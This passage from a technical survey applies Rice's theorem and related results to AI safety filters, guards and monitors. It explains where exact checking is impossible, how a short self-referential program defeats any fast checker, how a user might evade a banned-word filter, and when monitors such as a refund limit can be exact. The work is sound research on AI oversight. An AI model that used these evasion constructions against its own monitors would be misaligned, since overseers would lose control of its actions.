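The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), which reduces the halting problem to the question of whether a machine will harm people. It uses the program t with harm as its second line, so the program runs a on i and then does something harmful. This program does harm if and only if a stops on i, so no procedure can recognise every harmful program. Pérez-Acle reuses this construction, as do Amer and colleagues.

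This proof does not depend on superintelligence. The program that defeats the checker can be a few lines long and need not plan or understand anything, so the result applies as much to a word processor's macros as to an advanced AI. The title is also broader than the proof, which is about predicting harm from a program's description. People can contain a system in other ways, such as by giving it no means of doing the harm.

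*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models. Developers often use a second model to judge whether a text is acceptable, and that text may be a program. The paper assumes that the developer permits some behaviours and forbids others, and that a program's text is permissible exactly when its behaviour is. Rice's theorem then implies that no procedure can separate the permissible programs from the rest. Since a procedure can easily recognise which texts are programs, no procedure can separate permissible from impermissible text in general either.

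The argument applies to both prompts and outputs, since either can contain code. Glukhov and colleagues state that their result implies undecidability only for programs and similar step-by-step instructions. They concede that it "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose memory, inputs and outputs are limited. But they think the difficulty remains in practice, and point to malware detection, where analysts have long struggled to work out what a hostile program does.

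### When a perfect filter can exist

Amer and colleagues study the same problem for every rule about a model's output, including rules that have nothing to do with programs. Their preprint, from Santa Clara University, is dated 5 November 2026 and labelled version 0.1. They treat the model as a function G(u, r) that returns an output for a prompt u and a random seed r. A policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is a procedure that reads a prompt and an output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

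Their Theorem 1 assumes that every finite string is a possible output of the model, for some prompt and some seed. Under that assumption:

- An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.
- If B is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a guard that passes everything permitted also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

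One direction is immediate, because a procedure that decides B is itself an exact guard. The other direction is harder, because a guard takes the prompt as well as the output as input, and it only has to be correct on outputs that the prompt could have produced. To use the guard to test a string w, one must therefore first find a prompt that can produce w.

This step requires the assumption. One can try every combination of prompt and seed in turn until the model produces w, and the search must end because w is a possible output. The guard's verdict on w with that prompt then shows whether w is in B, so B is decidable.

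For the second part, suppose this test gave the wrong answer for only finitely many strings. Adding a list of those strings and their correct answers to the test would give a procedure that decides B. So if B is undecidable, the test must give the wrong answer for infinitely many strings.

These steps are correct, and the proof is short enough to check by hand, so it matters little that the paper is an early draft. Amer and colleagues present the theorem as a consequence of the work of Turing, Gödel and Rice, and note that several of their results are close to known ones. The theorem's contribution is to show that whether a guard can be exact depends only on the policy. If B is undecidable, a more intelligent guard still cannot be exact, even if it is itself a language model.

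The assumption about outputs is stronger than it looks. A model that will repeat any text a user supplies satisfies it only if the text can be of any length. Every deployed model has a maximum output length, so its possible outputs are finite in number and the theorem does not apply. Universality does not guarantee the assumption either, because universality concerns only the final answer, while a guard may read everything the model writes. Γ can give any string of 0s and 1s as its answer, but its full text always has a colon before the answer and an "end" marker after it, so most strings of tokens can never be its full text. Amer and colleagues point out that a weaker assumption is enough: the model can produce all the strings that the proof of undecidability uses. For a policy on harmful programs, these are programs like t.

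Even where the theorem applies, a guard that makes infinitely many errors can still have a very low error rate, because the strings it gets wrong may hardly ever occur.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

A question is decidable if a procedure can answer every case correctly in finite time. A regulator might instead ask only that every safe system can eventually produce evidence of its safety. Pérez-Acle, a researcher at Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, examines this weaker demand in his preprint, also from November 2026.

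He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs and needs evidence for each verdict, in a form that a machine can check in finite time. A category of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member. The procedure may run forever on non-members. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 gives the following results for three rules:

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
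|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running the program is enough to confirm a violation of the "never" rule. If the program performs the forbidden action at step 5,000, that number is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the program for 5,000 steps.

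Compliance, by contrast, cannot always be confirmed. For any program a and input i, we can write a program that runs a on i and then performs the forbidden action. This program complies exactly when a never stops on i. If a procedure could confirm compliance in every case where it holds, we could run that procedure alongside a on i. Either a would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

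The rule about secrets is harder to check because an observer may be unable to confirm even a leak. Consider a program that publishes 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs a on i and publishes 0 only if a stops. If a stops, the output is the same for both secrets, and the program complies because the rule ignores timing. If a never stops, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, which reveals the secret. An observer cannot confirm this leak, because an output that will never come looks the same as one that is late. Compliance is no easier to confirm, since a program that runs a on i and then publishes the secret itself complies only if a never stops.

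For similar reasons, no procedure can confirm every violation of the rule about answering, or every case of compliance. A program that runs a on i before answering breaks the rule exactly when a never stops. Another program could respond to request number n by running a on i for n steps and answering only if a has not stopped by then. That program answers every request exactly when a never stops. The proofs for all three rules are correct, and each uses a small variation of program t.

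#### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 explains the pattern. By this theorem, a category of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list a collection of finite records such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour includes one of them. "Opened the safe at its third action" is such a record, because nothing the program does afterwards can cancel it. "Has never opened the safe" is not, because the next action may open it. "Answers every request" fails too, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

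Half of the proof gives a procedure that runs the candidate program on the inputs in each listed record and confirms the program when its behaviour matches a record. The other half shows that a category without such a list cannot be confirmed. Suppose a program belongs to the category but would leave it by doing something more. Then a second program can behave like the first while running an arbitrary program *a* in the background, and do the extra thing only if *a* stops. This second program is in the category exactly when *a* never stops, so the category is not confirmable. A similar program, which goes silent when *a* stops, shows the same for categories that require an infinite amount of behaviour.

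Rice first described this procedure in 1953, for sets of numbers, and conjectured that no other kind exists. Mathematicians later proved this for the functions that programs compute, a result now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem. Pérez-Acle extends the theorem to actions.

ControlAI demands that developers show an AI "will not use forbidden capabilities." This requires showing that no prompt will ever make the AI use them, which no general method can do. One prompt that breaks the rule is enough to prove a violation, but testing harmless prompts can't prove compliance, however many are tested.

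Pérez-Acle suggests wording requirements in terms of a program's visible behavior, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This helps less with language models than with single programs. A record of a model's behavior can cover only finitely many inputs, so it again cannot confirm that the model "publishes a statement before acting, whatever the prompt" if the number of possible prompts is unlimited.

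#### A safe program that a rulebook misses

Any fixed rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a safe program, q. Program q searches for a certificate under the rulebook that q itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, then q would perform the action, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never certifies q, so q searches forever, never performs the forbidden action and is safe.

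Program q is not much longer than the certifier, the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was fewer than 950 characters longer than its certifier.

The previous two paragraphs contain a proof that q is safe, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. That rulebook cannot certify q, but a longer one could. The longer rulebook would then fail to certify some other safe program.

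### Where people misapply the theorem

Rice's theorem does not cover rules about text. A procedure can decide whether an output contains a banned phrase, or whether all its brackets are matched, by reading the output once. But whether a prompt will ever lead to an output that breaks such a rule can be undecidable. For example, checking whether a prompt will ever produce a page containing "marzipan" may require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

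The company could instead reject every prompt that contains the word. This is decidable, but it is a different rule, and a user could get around it by telling the model to assemble the word from its letters.

Another misunderstanding comes from the word "semantic". In Rice's theorem it refers to what a program does, but in ordinary English it refers to meaning, so a filter that looks for rude or misleading letters can be called semantic too. The theorem does not apply to letters because they are not programs. Such a filter may fail because nobody has defined rudeness precisely, but that is a different problem. Amer and colleagues similarly point out that anyone applying Rice's theorem to deception must first specify which property of which computations they mean.

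Some rules about meaning are undecidable for other reasons. If a policy forbids every false statement of arithmetic and permits every true one, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no exact guard exists for a model that can produce all such statements. If the statements involve addition but not multiplication, an exact guard does exist, because a procedure can decide whether each statement is true. Whether a rule about meaning has an exact guard therefore depends on the details of the rule.

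*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes one of the strongest claims, that any attempt to govern AI agents by judging their behaviour fails for mathematical reasons. Alan McCann, who works at the company Mashin, infers from Rice's theorem that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, cannot determine in general whether the program will break a policy. He infers the same about monitors that watch a program run and filters that judge outputs.

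The inference about static analysis is correct, but the one about monitors is too broad. A monitor does not have to predict anything if it sees each action before it happens and can compare it with a list. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact. They also point out that McCann is right when the forbidden action is handing over a text from an undecidable set, such as the set of harmful programs.

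McCann himself recommends a design in which programs declare each intended action and a gate approves or refuses it. He accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to this gate, because the gate judges the declaration, not the program. He also acknowledges that a filter avoids the theorem by checking outputs one at a time. He then argues instead that nobody can formally define what makes a sentence harmful, which may well be true but does not follow from Rice's theorem.

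The theorem also does not make any particular system impossible to verify. Amer and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) that engineers formally verified. They could do so because they wrote it with a proof in mind and had a precise specification to prove it against. Nobody designed a trained language model's weights to make a proof easy, and "only helps with cooking" is too imprecise to serve as a specification for one. These obstacles are serious, and may be insurmountable for the models that companies build today, but they come from how developers make and describe the models rather than from the theorem.

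## What time limits, finite machines and tolerated error change

Undecidability requires programs that can run without limit, and no real system allows that. A laptop has finite memory, a cloud service cuts off jobs that take too long, and a chat model stops after a maximum number of tokens. Within such a limit, a checker can find out what a program does on a given input by running it. Even the Goldbach prompt becomes easy to check, because if the model can write at most 10,000 tokens, the company can run it and see whether "marzipan" appears in the output.

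Strictly speaking, then, premise 4 is false of every computer and language model yet built. But a problem counts as decidable if some procedure would eventually solve it, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe and nobody knows the procedure. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard always exists for outputs of at most n characters, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. If the policy is undecidable, however, no single method can produce the right list for every n.

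A developer therefore needs to know how long checking takes, and how often a quicker check gives the wrong verdict.

### No faster than running the program

Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case a checker can't be much faster than the program it checks. Suppose a company lets each program run for T steps and forbids it to open a safe. A checker D reads the program's text and the number T. Its verdict is "permitted" if the program keeps the safe closed for T steps and "forbidden" if it doesn't, and D is never wrong. Someone then writes the following program, d:

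1. Run D on the text of d, with the time limit T.
2. If the verdict is "permitted", open the safe. If it is "forbidden", stop.

If D finishes early enough for d to act on the verdict within T steps, the verdict is wrong, because d opens the safe after "permitted" and stops without touching it after "forbidden". Since D is never wrong, d must run out of time before it can act. The correct verdict is then "permitted", because d has done nothing forbidden within T steps, but D reaches it too late for d to use.

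If D takes t steps to judge d, it follows that for large T

t ≥ T / c,

where c is a constant that depends on D and on how much D slows down when it runs inside another program. If d needs ten steps to imitate each step of D, a limit of a million steps forces D to spend about 100,000.

Program d is also short, because it contains T only as digits, but it can take very long to check. Raising the limit from a million steps to a billion adds three characters to d and makes the check about a thousand times as long.

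If a company needs a correct verdict on every program, reading a program is no faster in the worst case than running it for T steps in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything the program could damage. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong verdict or none at all.

Pérez-Acle also built these programs and ran them against eight checkers, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong every time about the programs written against it. One searched the text for the forbidden instruction. Another ran each program for half the limit, so when the limit was 1,024 steps, it permitted a program that opened the safe at step 515.

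### From a time limit to a memory limit

A program with no time limit but only m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so a program that hasn't opened the safe within 2ᵐ steps never will. Finite memory therefore acts as a time limit of T = 2ᵐ, and the bound on the checker becomes 2ᵐ / c.

Even a tiny memory makes this number of steps too large to run in practice. A hundred bits hold about twelve characters of text, but running 2¹⁰⁰ steps at a billion steps a second would take around 40 trillion years.

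However, the bound applies to a checker that is right about every program that runs for 2ᵐ steps, including programs with more than m bits of memory. Program d may well be one of those, since it has to run the checker. Nobody has proved that a checker needs anything like 2ᵐ steps if it only has to judge programs that fit into m bits. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most theorists believe that such problems have no fast method in the worst case, but this remains unproved.

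Pérez-Acle's result about memory is firmer. A checker that is always right about programs that use m bits of memory needs at least m bits, minus a constant, because otherwise program d could run the checker within m bits and make its answer wrong. A little over 2m bits are enough to check one program on one input: m to imitate the program and m to count its steps. The checker's memory is therefore a smaller problem than its running time.

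### Whether prompts meet the assumptions

The theorem assumes that a program can use its own text (self-reference) and can run any checker without slowing it down too much (efficient simulation). Ordinary programming languages allow both. A Python script can read its own file and run another script at nearly full speed, so an agent with a code interpreter could write and run program d if it had a copy of the checker.

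Self-reference is easy in a prompt too, since an instruction can mention "this message", but efficient simulation is hard. A chat model without tools would have to work through the checker in its chain of thought. If the checker is a neural network with a billion weights, those weights won't fit into a window of a million tokens, and one verdict takes at least a billion multiplications. Even the most accurate models would make a mistake long before finishing. A checker that is just a short list of banned words does fit into a prompt, so a user could defeat it with a version of program d, but rewording the request would be much easier.

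Even if a chat model met both assumptions, the theorem wouldn't matter much, because T is small. The software stops every answer after some thousands of tokens. With the computation needed for one answer, the developer can let the model finish and inspect the text before the user sees it.

A promise about the model is hard to check because there are so many possible prompts, an astronomical number for the million-token window considered earlier. Theorem 3 is about one program on one input, so it doesn't show that a developer must try every prompt. A single proof could cover all prompts, but none is known for a large trained network and a rule such as "only help with cooking".

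### How often a short test fails

Someone wrote program d solely to defeat a checker. To see what happens without such an opponent, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs were for a simple machine with three registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. The instructions included copying, counting, comparing, jumping, publishing a number and opening the safe. Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe.

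He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe stayed closed. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none, because every unsafe program opened the safe by step 123.

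These counts leave out the programs that Pérez-Acle couldn't classify. This may make the longer tests look slightly better than they are, since a program that keeps running without visibly repeating itself might open the safe late.

Random programs rarely defeat the test because a late violation usually requires a loop that counts for a long time and then leads to the forbidden instruction. Random instructions seldom form such a loop, but a person can write one in a few lines. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number k and opens the safe at step 2k + 3. With k = 1,000, it gets past a 2,000-step test, and a large enough k gets it past a test of any length.

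We therefore can't infer anything about deployed models from these percentages. Useful programs are full of long loops, and people don't write programs or prompts by choosing instructions at random. An attacker will also look for a program that the test misses, so the rarity of such programs in a random sample offers no protection. Pérez-Acle says that the simulation doesn't estimate how agents behave in use or how common hostile programs are.

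A longer test also doesn't remove every kind of error. Some programs comply with his rule about secrets by publishing the same endless sequence for both secrets, but publish it faster for one than for the other. Whenever the test stops, one run has published more than the other, so the test wrongly reports a leak. The deadline has changed the rule from "publishes the same sequence" to "has published the same amount so far". Depending on program length, this error affected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, and the share was no lower at 4,096 steps than at 64.

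### Which errors a regulator tolerates

A regulator who accepts some errors has to say what the error rate refers to. It could refer to each program separately, so that a checker that uses coin tosses must be right about every program with a probability of at least two thirds. Pérez-Acle shows that this tolerance doesn't help when programs have no time limit. One could run the checker on all sequences of coin tosses of length one, two, three and so on, and count how often it gives each verdict. The right verdict eventually gets more than half of the total, while the wrong one never gets more than a third. Waiting for a verdict to pass half would therefore always give the right answer without randomness, which is impossible.

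Limiting the average error over all the prompts or outputs that occur in practice is a far weaker requirement, because the checker may always be wrong about certain cases as long as those cases rarely occur. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on this average error.

They also show that for any model and any policy, even an undecidable one, there is a guard that never lets a forbidden output through and wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand of the model's outputs. Some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of what the model produces. The guard passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else.

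The proof shows only that the guard exists. To build it, somebody would have to work out which outputs in the set the policy permits, and no single method can do this for every set if the policy is undecidable. The set would also be far too large to store, since nearly every long answer a language model gives is new.

An average over ordinary use can also hide the cases that matter most. Amer and colleagues suppose that a share α of all uses come from an adversary, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ and then causes a loss of at least λ. If no use can cause a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

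α · σ · λ.

Suppose one use in a million is hostile, one hostile attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs a billion dollars. The expected loss is then at least 100 dollars per use. The guard's accuracy on everyone else's requests doesn't affect this minimum. These numbers are invented, and for a real model the success rate σ would be the hardest to estimate, because it changes as attackers learn.

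Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who writes a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs should specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it applies to. This would also make Miotti's standard for AlphaFold, a very confident estimate, more precise. A developer could be 99.99 per cent confident about next month's ordinary prompts but much less confident about a month in which a skilled group tries to break the model.

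### Filters that have to be fast

Developers often put a small filter in front of a large model, because running a second large model on every prompt would be expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This limit is unrelated to undecidability, since a filter with enough time could recognise those prompts. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that most specialists accept but nobody has proved.

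They prove a similar result for filters on outputs, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But in this proof they choose the standard of harm together with the model, and the filter can't consult that standard. The result therefore doesn't rule out a filter for a rule that anyone can check, such as a ban on one word.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to trust a filter merely because nobody has beaten it yet, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems rule out a fast filtering method that works for every model, but a fast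 filter may still work for a given company's model.

### Systems that always halt

If undecidability comes from programs that may run forever, a developer could try to build only systems that stop, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They note that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has L bits, someone could try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a "judge", a function that returns true for acceptable outputs. They call the question of whether every output is acceptable "decidable, though intractable".

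The fixed input length is essential here. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs some other program a for n steps and reports whether a has stopped. This program halts on every input, but no procedure can tell, for every a, whether the program will ever report a stop. Pérez-Acle uses this example to show that a guarantee of halting does not always make other properties decidable when there are infinitely many possible inputs, contrary to what Melo and colleagues write.

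Real models have a maximum input length, so the guarantee of decidability holds for them, but using it would take an impossible amount of computation. Melo and colleagues accept that every real computer is finite, and ask for systems with about 2⁸⁰ possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000. A million computers that each checked a billion cases a second would need 38 years to check 2⁸⁰ cases. An 80-bit input holds only ten characters, the length of "Bake a pie".

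Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that any one finite system is decidable but adds that checking it can be PSPACE-hard, at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete problems. He also argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures.

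The first point is sound, but it concerns the worst case. The second matters less to a developer who ships one model with fixed weights on known hardware and can require a new check before any changed version runs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, leaves open whether a particular statement about a particular system can be proved.

Melo and colleagues have a more practical proposal than trying every input. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed one it accepts. This works if the model always halts and the judge is correct. But they assume a judge instead of building one, and they say defining it is the main difficulty in practice. For a rule such as "no help with poisons", defining the judge is almost all of the work, and it still has to be done.

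Halting is easy to guarantee, and the limit on answer length already guarantees it for chat models. Melo and colleagues note that an agent can lose this guarantee because it calls the model in a loop that may never end. They suggest either a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The counter is more reliable, because a penalty stops only a system that pursues the objective it was given, and Melo and colleagues start from the worry that a trained model may pursue a different one.

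They say that halting doesn't guarantee alignment. An agent that deletes a company's files in its first second and then stops has met the halting requirement. Halting is still useful for a chat model, because a judge can examine the complete answer before anyone reads it. But an agent acts while it is still running, so something has to examine each action before it takes effect.

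## How computers are restricted to permitted programs, and what carries over to models

Premise 3 compares limiting a model to certain tasks with limiting a computer to certain programs. Administrators and phone makers routinely restrict which programs can run, and operating systems check what a running program tries to do before allowing it. But according to one well-known argument, nobody can restrict a general-purpose computer without making it work against its owner.

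### Doctorow's argument

The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow (2011) made this argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. He began with a rule of thumb that lawmakers use. They can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car, but they would not try to stop bank robbers by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

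According to Doctorow, a computer is like the wheel in this comparison, because nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes, that the law prohibits or that cost a company money. It looks more like the car because a program such as a spreadsheet seems to be a feature that the maker could leave out.

Companies that want such a machine sell what he calls an appliance, such as a games console that runs only approved games. The appliance is an ordinary general-purpose computer with software that keeps the owner from installing programs, seeing which ones are running or stopping them. He describes it as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His main example is Sony, which put a hidden installer on six million audio CDs. It installed a rootkit, a program that hides itself by making the operating system give false reports of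 which files and programs are present. The rootkit also blocked attempts to read the music files.

Doctorow expected regulators and lobby groups to seek similar controls as software came to run radios, cars and 3D printers. He admitted that some future programs would frighten him too. But he predicted that controls on PCs would always end in rootkits, and that controls on the internet would always end in surveillance and censorship. Williamson's *Cory Doctorow at 28c3* (2012) summarised the talk as a warning about personal liberty.

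The technical half of the argument is sound if "except" means that the computer must run every harmless program and no harmful one. Rice's theorem rules out an exact check for this, though Doctorow argued from the history of copy protection and offered no proof. The other half depends on who owns the machine. Sony had to hide its software because the computers' owners would have deleted it. A company that restricts its own laptops doesn't need to hide the restrictions, and neither does an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers and receives only text from users. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to Sony's position, because anyone who downloads them can remove the checks around the model.

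A list of approved programs has a gap if it includes an interpreter. Approving the Python interpreter, for example, also approves every program that anyone can write in Python. An agent with a code interpreter has the same gap, so a useful restriction has to cover the programs that the interpreter runs, or what those programs can do.

### Checks before a program runs

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each one first. As Pérez-Acle describes it, the verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Some of the programs it rejects are safe, and developers have to rewrite them in a form that it can verify.

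*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) classifies such a check as static analysis. In its model, static analysis can exactly enforce only decidable rules. One of the paper's examples is a rule against writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. The paper represents the boot sector as memory cells 0 to 511.

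No check can enforce this rule exactly for every program. But a checker could accept only programs in which every write instruction names a fixed cell above 511. It would finish in one pass through the text and never admit a program that damages the boot sector. However, it would also reject every program that calculates where to write, even if the result is always above 511.

Proof-carrying code leaves the hard work to the program's author, who has to supply a proof that the program is safe. The computer only checks the proof, which can be quick even if the author needed months to find it. The computer rejects programs without a proof, even safe ones. This method suits agents because it doesn't require trusting the program's author. A language model could write both the program and the proof, and the computer would reject the program if either contained a mistake. An English prompt can't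 come with such a proof, because no definition of English determines what the prompt will make a model do.

#### Languages in which every program stops

A developer can also restrict the programming language. If its only loop is "repeat n times", with n written into the program as a number, the longest a program can run can be calculated from its text. For example, with three nested loops of 1,000 repetitions each, the innermost instruction runs at most a billion times. Amer and colleagues point out that if every program stops within a number of steps computable from its text, a checker can run a program to find out whether it performs a harmful action. They add that restricting the format of programs without limiting what they compute doesn't help.

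Such a language can't contain its own interpreter. Suppose it did, and call the interpreter I, so that I(p, x) = p(x) for every program p and input x. Provided the language can add one to a number, it also contains the program

d(x) = I(x, x) + 1.

Running d on its own text gives d(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = d(d) + 1, which is a contradiction because no number equals itself plus one. In Python there is no contradiction because d would run forever on its own text, but every program in this language stops.

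A developer who lets an agent write programs only in such a language therefore does not give it a universal machine. The agent can still write programs for many ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list or adding up invoices, and for many harmful ones, such as deleting a folder of files, which takes a short loop.

#### Budgets

Ethereum, a network that runs programs handling digital money, charges for computation in units called gas. A transaction stops when it runs out of gas, so programmers can use a Turing-complete language without any program occupying the network forever. Pérez-Acle treats gas as a time limit of the kind discussed earlier, so an exact check is possible but takes about as much computation as running the program.

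Gas limits how long a program runs, but a harmful action may need only a few steps. Gas did not prevent the 2016 theft from programs on Ethereum.

### What a checker has to admit

The eBPF verifier works because nobody requires it to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 states the general principle. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let O be those that the checker must admit, such as the ones a company needs for its work. If A is the set the checker does admit, it has done its job when

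O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

In words, A contains everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. Permitted programs outside O may be in A or not.

According to the theorem, a checker that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. This is because such a checker is itself a procedure for deciding A, and any procedure for deciding A can serve as the checker. If the checker may fail to reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be confirmable.

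If O equals P, the only possible A is P. This is the case for Doctorow's impossible computer, which must run every harmless program. If O is smaller than P, a conservative list A may fit between them. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many, all are harmless, and a checker can recognise each one by reading its two lines.

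A smaller O doesn't guarantee that a list exists. If the checker must admit every safe program of the form "run a on i, then open the safe" and no unsafe one, it has to confirm that a never stops on i whenever that is true. No checker can do this, even if it may refuse all other programs.

#### The cost of a simple list

To see how much a simple list leaves out, Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain type with three, four or five states. These machines are so small that an exact method can classify all of them, which gives a standard for comparison. For each of his three rules he chose an easy test:

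| Rule | The list admits a machine if | Share of permitted machines admitted, 3 states | Share admitted, 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | It contains no instruction to open the safe | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Publish the same output for both secrets | It publishes nothing | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Answer every request | It has no loops | 100% | 100% |

None of the lists includes a forbidden machine. The first list leaves out machines that contain the forbidden instruction but never reach it. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 are safe, and the list includes about 1,330 of them. There are more than five million machines with five states, and the list leaves out over half of the safe ones.

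These losses come from the crudeness of the tests, not from undecidability, since every machine could be classified exactly. More careful methods lose less. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in his simple programming language, using methods that gave a verdict only when they had finite evidence for it. These methods made no mistakes, and they settled 98.2 per cent of the programs for the rule about the safe and, for the rule about secrets, 42.6 per cent of those whose correct classification he could establish.

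A list of permitted programs is useful to the extent that it covers what people want to do, and counting the programs it excludes is a poor measure of that. A list with only one chess engine on it excludes nearly every safe program, but someone who only wants to play chess loses nothing. For a general language model, most of what people want could fall outside the list.

### Monitors

A monitor avoids judging the whole program by waiting until the program is about to do something. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor could enforce if it watches the steps of a program and stops the program before a violation. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

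- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Each requires that some specified bad thing never happens. "Only the accounts department may open this file" is a safety property, because the bad thing is a single attempt by someone outside the department to open the file.

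A rule against revealing secrets fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a patient's diagnosis and then writes to her employer, "She will be away on Thursday." Whether this message reveals anything about the diagnosis depends on what the agent would have written if the diagnosis had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops any attempt to send. The rule also blocks harmless messages, so it works like a conservative list. Several monitors can run side by side to enforce all their rules together.

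However, Hamlen and colleagues show that some rules meet Schneider's three conditions even though no monitor can enforce them. They also distinguish two reasons enforcement can fail. The monitor may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no other monitor that sees the same events will do better. Or it may observe them but lack the computing power to recognise a violation, in which case a different monitor might succeed.

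#### When a monitor can be exact

Amer and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that a rule has an exact monitor if and only if the set of action sequences that break the rule is decidable. An exact monitor stops every program just before its first forbidden action and never stops a program otherwise. The theorem applies to rules that stay broken whatever actions follow.

An exact monitor gives us a procedure that decides Bad. For any sequence of actions, we can run the monitor on the first action, then on the first two, and so on to the end, to find out whether a program could perform the whole sequence under the monitor. Because the monitor is exact, the sequences it allows are precisely the permitted ones. Conversely, a procedure that decides Bad can serve as the monitor by checking at each step whether the next action would make the sequence bad.

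A list of forbidden actions meets this condition, which is why a monitor can enforce such a list without having to predict the program.

### An agent with a refund limit

Suppose a company lets an agent refund at most $500 a day through its payment system. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs. He is right, since the agent might write a program that runs another program *a* on an input *i* and then pays out $501. The program reaches that payment only if *a* halts on *i*, which no analysis can decide for every *a* and *i*.

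A monitor between the agent and the payment system can enforce the limit with a single addition. It keeps the total s of the refunds already paid that day, starting at zero. When the agent requests a refund of x dollars, the monitor allows it if

s + x ≤ 500

and then adds x to s. If the agent requests $200, $250, $100 and $50, the monitor allows the first two, refuses the third because the total would be $550, and allows the fourth, which brings the total to exactly $500.

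The monitor refuses a payment if it would take the total above the limit, and only then. Since the total starts below the limit, it never exceeds it, whatever the prompt, the model's weights or the programs the agent writes. If the agent runs program a on input i and a never stops, the agent requests no payment and so keeps to the rule.

This proof depends on three conditions. The monitor must reject negative amounts, or a refund of minus $1,000 would make room for more spending. It must check the total and update it in one step, or two requests arriving together could both use the same remaining $50. Every payment must also go through the monitor. If the agent can also issue vouchers, or email a colleague and ask for a bank transfer, the monitor limits only part of what the agent can give away.

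#### McCann's version

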